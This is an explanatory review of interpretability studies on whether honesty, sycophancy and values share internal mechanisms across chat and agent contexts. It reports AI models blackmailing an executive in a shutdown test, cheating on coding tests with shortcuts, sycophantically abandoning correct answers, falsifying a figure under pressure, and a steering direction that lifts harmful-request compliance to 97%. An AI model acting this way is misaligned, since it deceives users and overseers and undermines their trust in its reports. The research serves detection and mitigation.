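The number of edges two circuits share is also an unreliable guide to whether one can replace the other. Rai and colleagues divided the number of edges found in both circuits by the number found in at least one. The median was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit could replace the other. It was about the same for pairs in which only one could (0.55) as for pairs in which both could (0.54).

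### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

The usual way of finding circuits can completely hide differences in mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing equal parts of two tasks that Llama handles differently, addition and entity binding, and looking for a single circuit.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
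| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's task, yet the mixed circuit does well on both. Its performance in the bottom row doesn't show that the model adds numbers and looks up boxes by one mechanism, because most of its edges appear in only one of the separate circuits, 15% in the one for addition and 55% in the one for entity binding. Another 28% appear in both, and 2% are new. The method averages over all the prompts, so it keeps edges that matter a lot to either task.

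A developer could easily make this mistake with honesty by pooling honest answers from the chat with honest reports from the coding agent, finding one circuit that accounts for both, and concluding that they share a mechanism. But a circuit that simply combined the advice patterns from the chat with the agent's habit of copying the summary line would pass the same test. The developer needs to find a circuit in each context separately and then test each one in the other context.

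This works only if the developer already knows where to draw the line between contexts. Rai and colleagues suggest finding that line from the model's internals, by first grouping prompts according to which edges matter for each. The method used no labels for the variants, but it put them in different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split, so the method seems to detect only clear differences.

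### The same heads with different inputs

Other evidence points toward more sharing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task ("The capital city of Japan is") with prompts that show it through examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task (for example, "cities" for capitals and "opposite" for antonyms). Across 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

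One of the shared heads produces "cities" when the task is naming capitals and "companies" when the task is naming manufacturers. A head used for both instructions and examples could still function differently in each case, so Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average activations under one style of prompt and inserted them into a bare prompt, "Japan:", which gives no clue about the task. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have this effect. This is much better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap in heads alone.

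The shared heads also help explain why behavior varies. Llama's accuracy at giving antonyms differed up to fourfold between prompts that asked for the same thing. Prompts that led to correct answers activated the heads more strongly, and when the researchers increased the heads' activity, some of the failed prompts began to work. So inconsistent behavior is not good evidence of separate mechanisms either, since the same mechanism may just be too weakly activated.

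But these heads are only part of how the model represents a task, and they account for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The researchers also selected them for being readable as words, using a lenient standard. A head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts. Earlier research found that instructions and examples use mostly different heads to produce function vectors, another internal signal that starts a task. Both findings may well be right. If so, the model shares one part of its task machinery between instructions and examples, but not another.

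The results also differ because Rai and colleagues counted connections, while Yang and colleagues counted heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows how a head can stay the same while its inputs change. The researchers traced a separate circuit for each prompt, including the signals that pass between components, instead of averaging over many prompts.

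They used the task about Mary and John. In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two clean groups according to whether the right name came first or second in the opening clause. A head in the ninth layer helps move the right name to the output in both groups. When that name comes second, the head receives a signal that an automatic labeling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that signal would pick out the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. (A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are suggestive at best.)

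Franco and colleagues found something similar when they gave a multilingual model the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused many components across the languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

The difference between GPT-2's two circuits matters for predicting its behavior only if it sometimes changes the answer. Rai and colleagues report that GPT-2 is right about 99% of the time with either order of names, so the difference doesn't matter for ordinary sentences. With three names, its accuracy falls to 60.8%. Nobody has shown that the "parallel pair" signal causes this drop, but a mechanism that selects the second of two names could plausibly fail when there are three.

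### Agreeing, flattering and giving in

Honesty is harder to study this way because an honest answer can take many forms. Several groups have instead studied a common failure of honesty called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of the truth.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Suppose a user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5. If the model agrees, although it says 6 when asked neutrally, that is sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6 and the model agreed, that would be genuine agreement. If the model tells the user they are brilliant, that is sycophantic praise, whatever answer it gives. The researchers computed a direction for each behavior by subtracting averages, using nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts.

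In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then recovered somewhat from layer 30 onward. The praise direction's similarity to both agreement directions stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Steering was also selective. Steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.63 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviors changed by only 1.02 points on average. The effects were less selective elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise changed its rate by 38.75 points but also changed one of the other behaviors by 7.89.

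In a test of longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, steering Qwen toward sycophantic agreement made it give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns when steering it toward genuine agreement. But in the same test, the two kinds of steering had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10).

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that behaviors with the same label can have different mechanisms. They have good evidence that this is true of praise and agreement, but their experiments do not seem to rule out a simpler explanation for the two kinds of agreement.

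Suppose the later layers contain one feature for agreeing with the user and another for giving the correct answer. Each reply can then be written as two numbers, the first being 1 if it agrees and the second being 1 if it is correct. Genuine agreement is (1, 1), sycophantic agreement is (1, 0), correct disagreement is (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement is (0, 0). The direction for a behavior is its own average minus the average of all the other replies. If the four kinds are equally common, this gives:

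sycophantic agreement: (1, 0) − (1/3, 2/3) = (2/3, −2/3)

genuine agreement: (1, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3)

The cosine similarity of these two directions is 0, even though both kinds of agreement use the same agreement feature. In early layers, before the model has computed the right answer, only the first number would be present and the similarity would be 1. This fall from 1 to 0 is very close to the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 that the researchers measured.

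The steering results fit this explanation too. Steering toward sycophantic agreement would strengthen agreement and weaken correctness. If the user is wrong, both changes push the model toward the user's answer. If the user is right, the two roughly cancel out, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

This doesn't prove that the model has a single agreement feature. Researchers could test for one by computing a direction from all agreeing replies, true and false together, and removing it. If both kinds of agreement then became rarer, they would share an important part of their mechanism. Until someone runs this test, directions at right angles are weak evidence that the two kinds of agreement have separate mechanisms.

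### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long had to decide whether two abilities depend on the same part of the mind. A patient with brain damage might lose the ability to recognize faces but still recognize objects. This could mean that the brain handles the two separately, or only that faces are harder to recognize. A second patient who recognizes faces but not objects makes it much less likely that faces are simply harder. Researchers call this pattern, in which each ability can fail while the other survives, a *double dissociation*.

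In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models. They compared factual sycophancy, in which a model stops correcting a false claim and accepts it, with opinion sycophancy, in which it stops being neutral and adopts the user's opinion. In each conversation, the user made a statement, the assistant disagreed, and the user pushed back with a stock phrase such as "That's not correct." In one example, the user claimed that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria. After the user pushed back, Gemma-3-12B apologized for its accurate correction and said it was malfunctioning.

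The researchers trained probes and computed steering directions on one kind of sycophancy, then tested them on the other. Each probe score below is the chance that the probe rates a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each steering figure is the largest change in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
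|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Probe trained on factual, tested on factual / opinion | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinion, tested on opinion / factual | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with factual / opinion direction | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with opinion / factual direction | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |

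Either direction works about equally well on both kinds of sycophancy in Gemma, but in Llama each direction works best on its own kind. The dissociation in Llama is substantial but incomplete, because the direction for the other kind still moved the rates by 11 and 19 points. The dissociation was also useful for reducing sycophancy. Before the quality of Llama's answers suffered too much, the researchers could reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% with a single combined direction, and to 9% and 7% with two separate directions.

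Gemma and Llama both give in to users, but they differ in whether this sycophancy has one mechanism. A developer therefore can't learn the answer for Llama by studying Gemma, just as Putnam thought we can't learn what pain is in an octopus by studying a human brain.

Judging by behavior alone, someone would probably guess, wrongly, that Gemma was the model with two mechanisms. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma gave in on 74.0% of the factual conversations but only 25.9% of those about opinions. Llama gave in on 33.6% and 44.0%, respectively.

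We should be cautious about the size of the contrast. The steering directions come from layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama, and the Qwen results show that the similarity of two directions can change a great deal with depth. Gemma's probes may also be detecting wording. A simple classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as well as the probes. Perhaps Gemma tends to apologize in the same words whenever it gives in. The steering results are harder to explain this way, since they show that the direction affects whether the model gives in.

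Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy into three hypothesized modes. Across 948 situations involving social pressure, the modes produced very similar replies, and a classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onward, a linear boundary in the activations separated the modes perfectly.

Perfect separation is weaker evidence of three mechanisms than it seems, because a probe can tell conversations apart simply by their topics. Baez and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy, and it was perfect in both models, including Gemma, where one direction steers both kinds. Jain and colleagues' better evidence is that the modes emerge at different stages of processing and rely on distinct attention circuitry.

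### Values from training and values from a prompt

Sycophancy is a failure to act on a value. The steering experiment by Han and colleagues, described earlier, concerns values themselves. They call the values a model expresses without instructions intrinsic, and those a prompt tells it to hold prompted. To remove from one direction the part that lies along the other, they subtract its projection. For an intrinsic direction v and a prompted direction p, the leftover is:

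v − ((v · p) / (p · p)) p

Here v · p is the same sum of pairwise products as in cosine similarity. If v = (3, 1) and p = (2, 4), then v · p is 6 + 4 = 10 and p · p is 4 + 16 = 20, so the formula subtracts half of p, which is (1, 2), from v. This leaves (2, −1), which is at right angles to p because 2×2 − 1×4 = 0. If we swap the roles of v and p, v · v is also 10, so the formula subtracts all of v from p and leaves (−1, 3).

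Each leftover is about 71% as long as its original direction. The two percentages are always equal because they depend only on the angle between the original directions. So if one leftover steers the model much better than the other, it can't be because the subtraction removed a larger share of the weaker one.

The imbalance between the leftovers on the English questionnaire also appears across languages. Averaged over five languages, the intrinsic leftover kept 27% of its direction's effect on the Qwen model, while the prompted leftover kept 73%. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words and had another model score the replies, each leftover kept about half of its direction's effect. The imbalance seems to depend on the kind of test, so it may not show that prompting adds a mechanism of its own while intrinsic expression adds very little.

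The parts that the intrinsic and prompted mechanisms don't share have different effects. Steering with the intrinsic part makes replies more varied. The neurons behind it tend to respond to situations in which a value matters, even if nobody names the value. For achievement, they respond to mentions of personal projects and overcoming setbacks, among other things. Steering with the prompted part makes the model repeat a narrow set of words, such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

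Prompting also adds a component shared across values. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each of the ten values. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. They suspected that the shared component represents general compliance with instructions. To test this, they gave models harmful requests with system prompts that encouraged compliance, and steered the models along the average of the ten differences. On one set of requests, the attack success rate for Llama rose from 13.3% to 97.2%.

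Intrinsic and prompted values still rely on many of the same neurons. Han and colleagues sorted the neurons that contribute to the two directions and found that more contributed to both than to only one, at every cutoff they tried. In the larger Qwen model, amplifying the shared neurons raised questionnaire scores by 1.44 points on average, compared with 0.39 for the purely intrinsic neurons and 0.86 for the purely prompted ones.

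The general compliance mechanism is the worrying one for honesty. Suppose the coding agent's system prompt tells it to report results truthfully, while the chat has no such instruction. Both may behave honestly, but some of the agent's honesty could come from a general tendency to do whatever the prompt asks. If a business then changed the prompt to ask for upbeat reports, the same tendency would push the agent toward less honest ones. A developer who wants to know how much of the agent's honesty is independent of the instruction could begin by removing it and testing the agent again.

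### How much of the evidence is about values

Of these seven studies, three concern simple tasks such as recalling capitals and completing sentences about Mary and John, three concern sycophancy, and only the one by Han and colleagues concerns values directly. The sycophancy research also relies partly on simple tasks, since Vennemeyer and colleagues took their main directions from arithmetic and easy facts. The most detailed evidence that one behavior can have several mechanisms therefore comes from the behaviors least related to values.

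The models are also small by current standards. The experiments on sycophancy and values use questionnaires, single questions and conversations, but they don't compare a model in chat with one acting as an agent that uses tools, which is the comparison the company needs.

Baez and colleagues' method would suit that comparison. A developer would collect several hundred honest and dishonest answers from the chat and as many reports from the coding agent, compute an honesty direction for each context, and subtract each direction in both contexts. If subtracting the chat direction made the agent misreport its tests about as often as subtracting the agent's own direction did, the two contexts would share much of what keeps the model honest. If each subtraction reduced honesty only in its own context, the result would be a double dissociation.

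The labels for the agent's reports could come from its logs, which record what it did. The chat answers would be harder to label, because there is no log to check when the answer is advice about how to word an update.

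## Can one shared feature lead to different behavior?

Even if the chat assistant and the coding agent share an honesty feature, that feature might not keep both of them honest. Later parts of the network may respond to it differently when the model is advising a person than when it is reporting on its own work.

### How a feature's effect depends on the context

Let the honesty score be the model's score for a true answer minus its score for a false one. The *sensitivity* of this score to an activation is how much the score changes when that activation rises by one unit and the others stay the same. An active feature adds its strength times its direction to the activations, so to a first approximation:

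effect on the honesty score = strength × (direction · sensitivity)

The dot again means a sum of pairwise products. Researchers use this formula to estimate how much each part of a network matters, because testing every part separately would take too long (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*).

Take a network with just two activations, and a feature with direction (1, 0) that is active at strength 3. The sensitivities are (2, 0) in the chat and (−0.5, 1) in the coding agent, which gives:

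chat: 3 × (1 × 2 + 0 × 0) = 6

coding agent: 3 × (1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1) = −1.5

A probe would find the feature equally active in both contexts, but the feature makes the model more honest in chat and slightly less honest as an agent. Raising the second activation would make the agent more honest, but this feature doesn't affect that activation.

Training could plausibly cause one feature to lead to different behavior in different settings. Suppose the feature represents "the truth will disappoint the reader". In the chat, later layers might use it to produce advice to break bad news early, since that is what good advice looks like. In the agent, they might use it to produce a softer report, because graders in training preferred reports that sounded successful.

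The formula is approximate because the sensitivities change as the activations change. A better estimate adds half the curvature times the strength squared, where curvature is how fast the sensitivity changes along the feature's direction. If the curvature in the coding agent is 0.6, the effect at strength 1 is −0.5 + 0.3, or −0.2. At strength 3 it is −1.5 + 2.7, or +1.2, so the earlier estimate of −1.5 would have the wrong sign. A researcher who steered the agent at strength 3 would conclude that the feature promotes honesty, even if it usually operates at strength 1, where it reduces honesty.

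Zhang and Wang flag unreliable estimates by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. A ratio near 1 means the sign could be wrong, and in this example the ratio is 1.8. They also found that the curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. Across three model families, the curvature was 2 to 66 times what you would expect from the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So even careful study of the feature by itself wouldn't show when its effect reverses.

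In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found directions in real models that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B scored a random wealth-seeking answer above a random alternative 97% of the time, yet adding it made the model less likely to choose wealth-seeking answers. They found such directions in all three models they tried and for all five concepts, including truthfulness. They selected the strongest cases, so their results don't show how common these directions are.

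When Torop and colleagues added a normal direction, later attention heads that detect the concept tended to respond as if it were present, and when they added an inverted one, as if it were absent. This response alone correctly classified 82% of 90 directions as normal or inverted before the model had written anything.

A direction's effect can also vary between prompts. Torop and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which steering had the intended effect on most inputs but the opposite effect on between 3% and 50% of them. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 behaviors in a small Llama model. Steering worked better when the differences between paired examples, one showing the behavior and one not, all pointed in similar directions. A developer who has averaged several hundred honest and dishonest answers could check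 whether their differences do so before relying on the average.

### Two features for green

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. These labels can miss important differences. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the color of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green, active on the same word of the prompt and in similar layers. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

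The effective feature fed into features for naming colors, including one for saying "green", while the other fed into features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. It was also active in the question about grass, but there it had no effect on the answer. In the formula, the sensitivity along its direction was close to zero.

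To find such connections, Goel and colleagues calculated how strongly each feature would directly affect each later one, then gave more weight to pairs that are often active together. They tested whether this information helps predict a feature's effect. For each of ten prompts, they gathered three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer when suppressed. They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

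| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual labels, Opus did only a little better than chance. With the downstream features, it scored 0.355, which is better but still far from reliable, and the test covered only ten groups. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

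The weighting also limits what the method can predict about new situations. It uses statistics on which features have been active together, so a connection that matters only in some rare situation will rank low. If the honesty feature connects to something unusual when the test program crashes, a list of its ordinary connections may well omit that connection.

### Representing a value without acting on it

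Goel and colleagues used the same method on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the model in another fictional shutdown scenario, in which the person responsible for the shutdown is having an affair. Haiku generally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it blackmail the person when strengthened.

The effective feature and one of the ineffective ones had similar labels. Goel and colleagues think the ineffective one connects to features for describing a willingness to act, while the effective one connects to features for acting on it.

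The same distinction applies to values. A model needs some representation of honesty to explain what honesty is, write a novel about a swindler, or judge whether someone else's report is honest. It can do all of these without that representation influencing what it reports about its own work. If researchers look for an honesty feature by having a model read about honest and dishonest people, they may find one that the model uses to describe honesty but that has little effect on whether the model is honest.

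Language models often fail to use information they contain, even when no moral question is involved. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models navigate to a goal on a five-by-five grid while seeing only the adjacent cells. They trained a probe to identify from the activations which move had the highest expected payoff, given what the model had seen so far. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2% of positions.

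The probe learned from labeled examples, so it might combine information that the model never puts together. The result shows only that the information was available, not that the model had in some sense judged the other move better. Steering along the probe's direction also had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues got better results with a direction based on how the activations naturally change when the payoffs change. Steering with it raised the larger Qwen model's score on a simulated shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452.

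Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found an even clearer separation between what a model represents and how it behaves. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it is final or they could still win the money back. A small Gemma model represents this difference, and a direction for it also distinguished the two cases on new prompts. But steering the model either way along that direction did not change the median wager.

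The most relevant experiment on moral choices is in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will receive a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should enter, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently favored the true figure. But it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts when told that it was Dana.

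In the scenarios that passed screening, about one time in five the model took the action it had judged wrong. It did so less often in matched versions without the pressure. The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter. This was also true in the versions without pressure, so it can't explain the whole gap between the model's judgments and its actions. It may explain part of the gap, because reasoning about the stakes before acting moved the model's choices back toward its own judgment.

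This gap seems to depend on a model's post-training. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the research institute Ai2's Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, but Reblitz-Richardson detected the gap only in Meta's model. Reblitz-Richardson's earlier work suggested that models form a broad representation of morality in pretraining but use only a narrow part of it when deciding whether to refuse a request. Two developers could therefore start with the same moral features and get different behavior if their training connects those features to actions differently. The new study measured only choices, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

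Like models, people don't always act on the values they report. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models and people reported on a questionnaire with those they acted on when choosing advice. The correlation was about 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. A mismatch between judgment and action is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a value altogether, and better evidence that the value isn't stable. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between reported values and actions widens sharply when models work as agents, so an honesty feature found in chat may be a poor guide to what a coding agent will report.

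### One feature behind blackmail and cheating

A feature that does affect behavior can affect it in very different ways. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience one of 171 emotions. They found a direction for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm", by subtracting averages of the model's activations on these stories. They call these functional emotions and stress that the results don't show that the model feels anything.

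The "desperate" direction is active in several unrelated contexts. One is a chat where the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The "loving" direction is also active there, which Sofroniew and colleagues connect with the model's tendency to reply with empathy. According to Anthropic's shorter article with the same title (2026), the "desperate" direction also becomes more active as the model decides to blackmail an executive in a shutdown scenario, and as it repeatedly fails at a programming task with impossible requirements.

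Steering showed that the "desperate" direction contributes to both blackmail and cheating. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised this rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. The two directions had the same effects on how often the model cheated on the programming tasks, for example by using a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem.

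A developer who saw only the behavior might treat blackmail and test cheating as separate problems and fix them one at a time. If the developer knew about the shared direction, they would have reason to expect that whatever makes the model "desperate" in one context could cause trouble in others. They still couldn't predict what kind of trouble, because that depends on what the model could gain in the situation and what tools it has. Anthropic suggests monitoring such directions as an early warning. Monitoring could catch cases that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, since steering toward desperation sometimes led to cheating while that reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

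Moderate levels of "anger" increased blackmail, but at high levels the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its own leverage. This illustrates why the first-order formula becomes unreliable for strong interventions.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those on Haiku, where only one of several desperation features led to blackmail. An average over many stories could easily combine a feature for describing desperation with one for acting on it, and the combined direction would still affect behavior. The two studies also used different models.

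*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these directions emotions because human emotions have variable neural signatures, whereas the patterns in Claude are consistent and don't reorganize attention and motivation as emotions do in living things. Since this objection concerns the comparison with human emotions, it doesn't undermine the finding that one direction can increase both blackmail and cheating.

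### When moral judgments affect grammar

A feature can also influence a task to which it is irrelevant. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic goodness separate. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and mentioned an unrelated object, such as a wristwatch, at one of four price levels.

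People easily separated moral, grammatical and economic value. The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 for grammar to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water projects. Its moral and economic ratings were even more closely correlated, at 0.73.

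Some larger models also had the problem. The closed models kept grammar separate from morality, but some did not keep price separate, including GPT-5.4 nano, where the correlation between morality and price was 0.46. Moral ratings stayed close to human ones and hardly depended on grammar or price, so the influence ran mostly from morality to the other ratings.

Cho and colleagues then reversed the moral direction's contribution to Qwen2.5 7B's activations. This made the model worse at moral judgment, lowering its correlation with human ratings from 0.92 to as little as 0.68 on one set of scenarios. But it made the model better at judging prices, raising the correlation with the true prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its grammar ratings improved too. The same direction therefore helps with one task and interferes with two others. (Simply removing the direction had no reliable effect, and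 the researchers don't know why.)

Entanglement could affect honesty as well. Suppose a coding agent's internal feature for a good report depends partly on whether the report is true and partly on whether it is well organized and shows successful work. The agent might then represent a polished report that hides three failed tests as better than a clumsy one that names them. If a developer strengthened this feature to make the agent more honest, the agent might mostly become more polished. Nobody has tested this, but the experiments on grammar and price give a reason to check. Cho and colleagues suspect that entanglement also helps explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow kind of harm makes it misbehave more widely.

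### When honesty should look different

A model can be right to behave differently in two contexts, as professional rules on honesty show. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information, in rare and documented cases, if telling the patient would itself cause serious harm. A lawyer's duty of candor is first to the court, even when the truth hurts the client. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, argue that a model should change how it applies a value when the relevant rule changes, and should otherwise stay the same. A model that treated doctors and lawyers exactly alike would look consistent but get some of these cases wrong.

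One test draws on professional codes in medicine, law, finance and national security, and covers honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. Twelve models recommended the appropriate action 95.9% of the time on average. They were much less consistent about the reasons. The share of answers that cited the right professional rule ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models.

A second experiment varied the stakes but kept the professional rule the same. Appropriate answers fell from 93.7% when the stakes were high to 83.4% when they were low. Some individual drops were much larger. In medical scenarios about honesty, Llama 3.1 70B disclosed what it should have in every high-stakes case but in only 8.8% of low-stakes ones.

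Medical confidentiality showed the opposite pattern. Gemma 3 27B kept information confidential, as it should have, in 92.5% of low-stakes cases but only 30.0% of high-stakes ones. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that both results may occur because models disclose more when the situation seems more serious, which improves their honesty scores and lowers their confidentiality scores. They didn't examine activations, so we don't know whether a single feature is responsible, but a feature that represents seriousness could have this effect.

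No professionals checked the test's reference answers, and the judges were language models that often disagreed. Still, every judge's scores showed an overall gap between high and low stakes, ranging from 9.2 to 11.3 points.

A developer therefore has to decide what honesty requires in the chat and in the coding agent's work before calling a difference between them a failure. Suppose the agent writes one report for the development team and another for a public status page. It may be right to leave the details of a security flaw out of the public report, since attackers could use them, but it would be wrong to tell either audience that all 40 tests passed if some had failed. Moving the launch from next month to tomorrow raises the stakes but doesn't change what the agent should tell each audience. A difference between reports written under the two deadlines would thus be much better evidence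 of an unstable value than a difference between the internal and public reports.

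## Does sharing a mechanism predict how behavior carries over to new situations?

Sharing a feature doesn't guarantee that two contexts produce the same behavior, but it might make the same behavior more likely. Researchers can test this by measuring how much of a mechanism carries over to a new situation and checking whether the behavior does too. The most direct test so far uses arithmetic, where the right answers are undisputed.

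### Sums in digits and in words

Unlike people, language models that can work out 2 + 5 often can't work out "two plus five". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. These were base models (not yet post-trained) with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

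The researchers asked whether a model does better on a worded problem when it uses the same neurons as it does for digits. To find those neurons, they paired each problem with a version that had the opposite sign:

1. Record the model's own answers to "44 + 22 =" and "44 − 22 =", say 66 and 22.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers 66 to 22, on a scale where the preference is 1 when it reads the first problem and 0 when it reads the second.
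3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference.

The estimate is a first-order one, like the formula for a feature's effect in the previous section:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the flipped version) × sensitivity

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the plus sign and 1 for the minus sign, and each extra unit of activation raises the preference by 0.02. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.02, or 0.04. The method never uses the correct answer, so it also works in formats where the model is usually wrong.

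The numeric circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average attribution on problems written in digits. Each of the other formats has a circuit defined the same way. The *overlap* between two circuits is the share of their combined neurons that appears in both. If each circuit has 100 neurons and they share 25, the overlap is 25/175, or about 0.14. The average overlap between digits and English words was close to this, at 0.145. The averages for Spanish and Italian were 0.078 and 0.069, so those circuits shared only about one neuron in seven and one in eight with the numeric circuit. Two random sets of this size would share about one in a hundred.

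A problem's *loading* is the sum of the attributions of the neurons in the numeric circuit when the model processes that problem. If the circuit had only three neurons, with attributions of 0.04, 0.03 and −0.01 on "forty-four plus twenty-two", that problem's loading would be 0.06.

In every model, the formats ranked in the same order by overlap as by accuracy. This alone is weak evidence, since English also dominates most training data. A better test is to compare models, and those whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeric circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian figure could be due to chance. More capable models might also simply have both more overlap and better accuracy.

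Comparing problems within one model avoids that difficulty. Loading was higher for correct answers in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The median correlation between loading and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. These correlations might still arise because harder problems lower both loading and accuracy.

De Varda and colleagues also checked that the numeric circuit affects the answer. While a model read the flipped problem, they set the circuit's neurons to their activations from the original problem. The more this restored the model's preference for the original answer, the more likely the model was to solve the problem. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much weaker for random neurons.

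### Failure is easier to predict than success

A model almost always got a worded problem wrong when it hardly used its numeric circuit. It was more likely to be right when it did use the circuit, but it still often failed.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems in English. It barely uses the numeric circuit on 400 of them and solves 8 of those. It uses the circuit on the other 600 and solves 360. Its overall accuracy is 36.8%, close to the real median. Predicting failure when the model barely uses the circuit would be right 98% of the time. Predicting success when it does use the circuit would be right only 60% of the time, because the model may add correctly and still, for instance, misread a number word or write the result wrongly.

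Part of this asymmetry comes from the low accuracy on worded problems. A typical model gets about 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so we can predict failure there without looking inside the model. Predicting failure in English is more impressive, because the typical model solves more than a third of the problems overall but almost none of those with low loading.

An inactive circuit doesn't always mean failure, either. Rai and colleagues found that Qwen's circuit for naming the first object in a list worked poorly on the eighth, but the model stayed accurate because it had another way to find later objects. The asymmetry probably holds only where a model has no second mechanism that gives the right answer. This may well be true of a base model that has rarely seen Italian sums. The coding agent has a second mechanism, copying the summary line, so its reports could be accurate without any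 honesty feature, at least when the test program doesn't crash.

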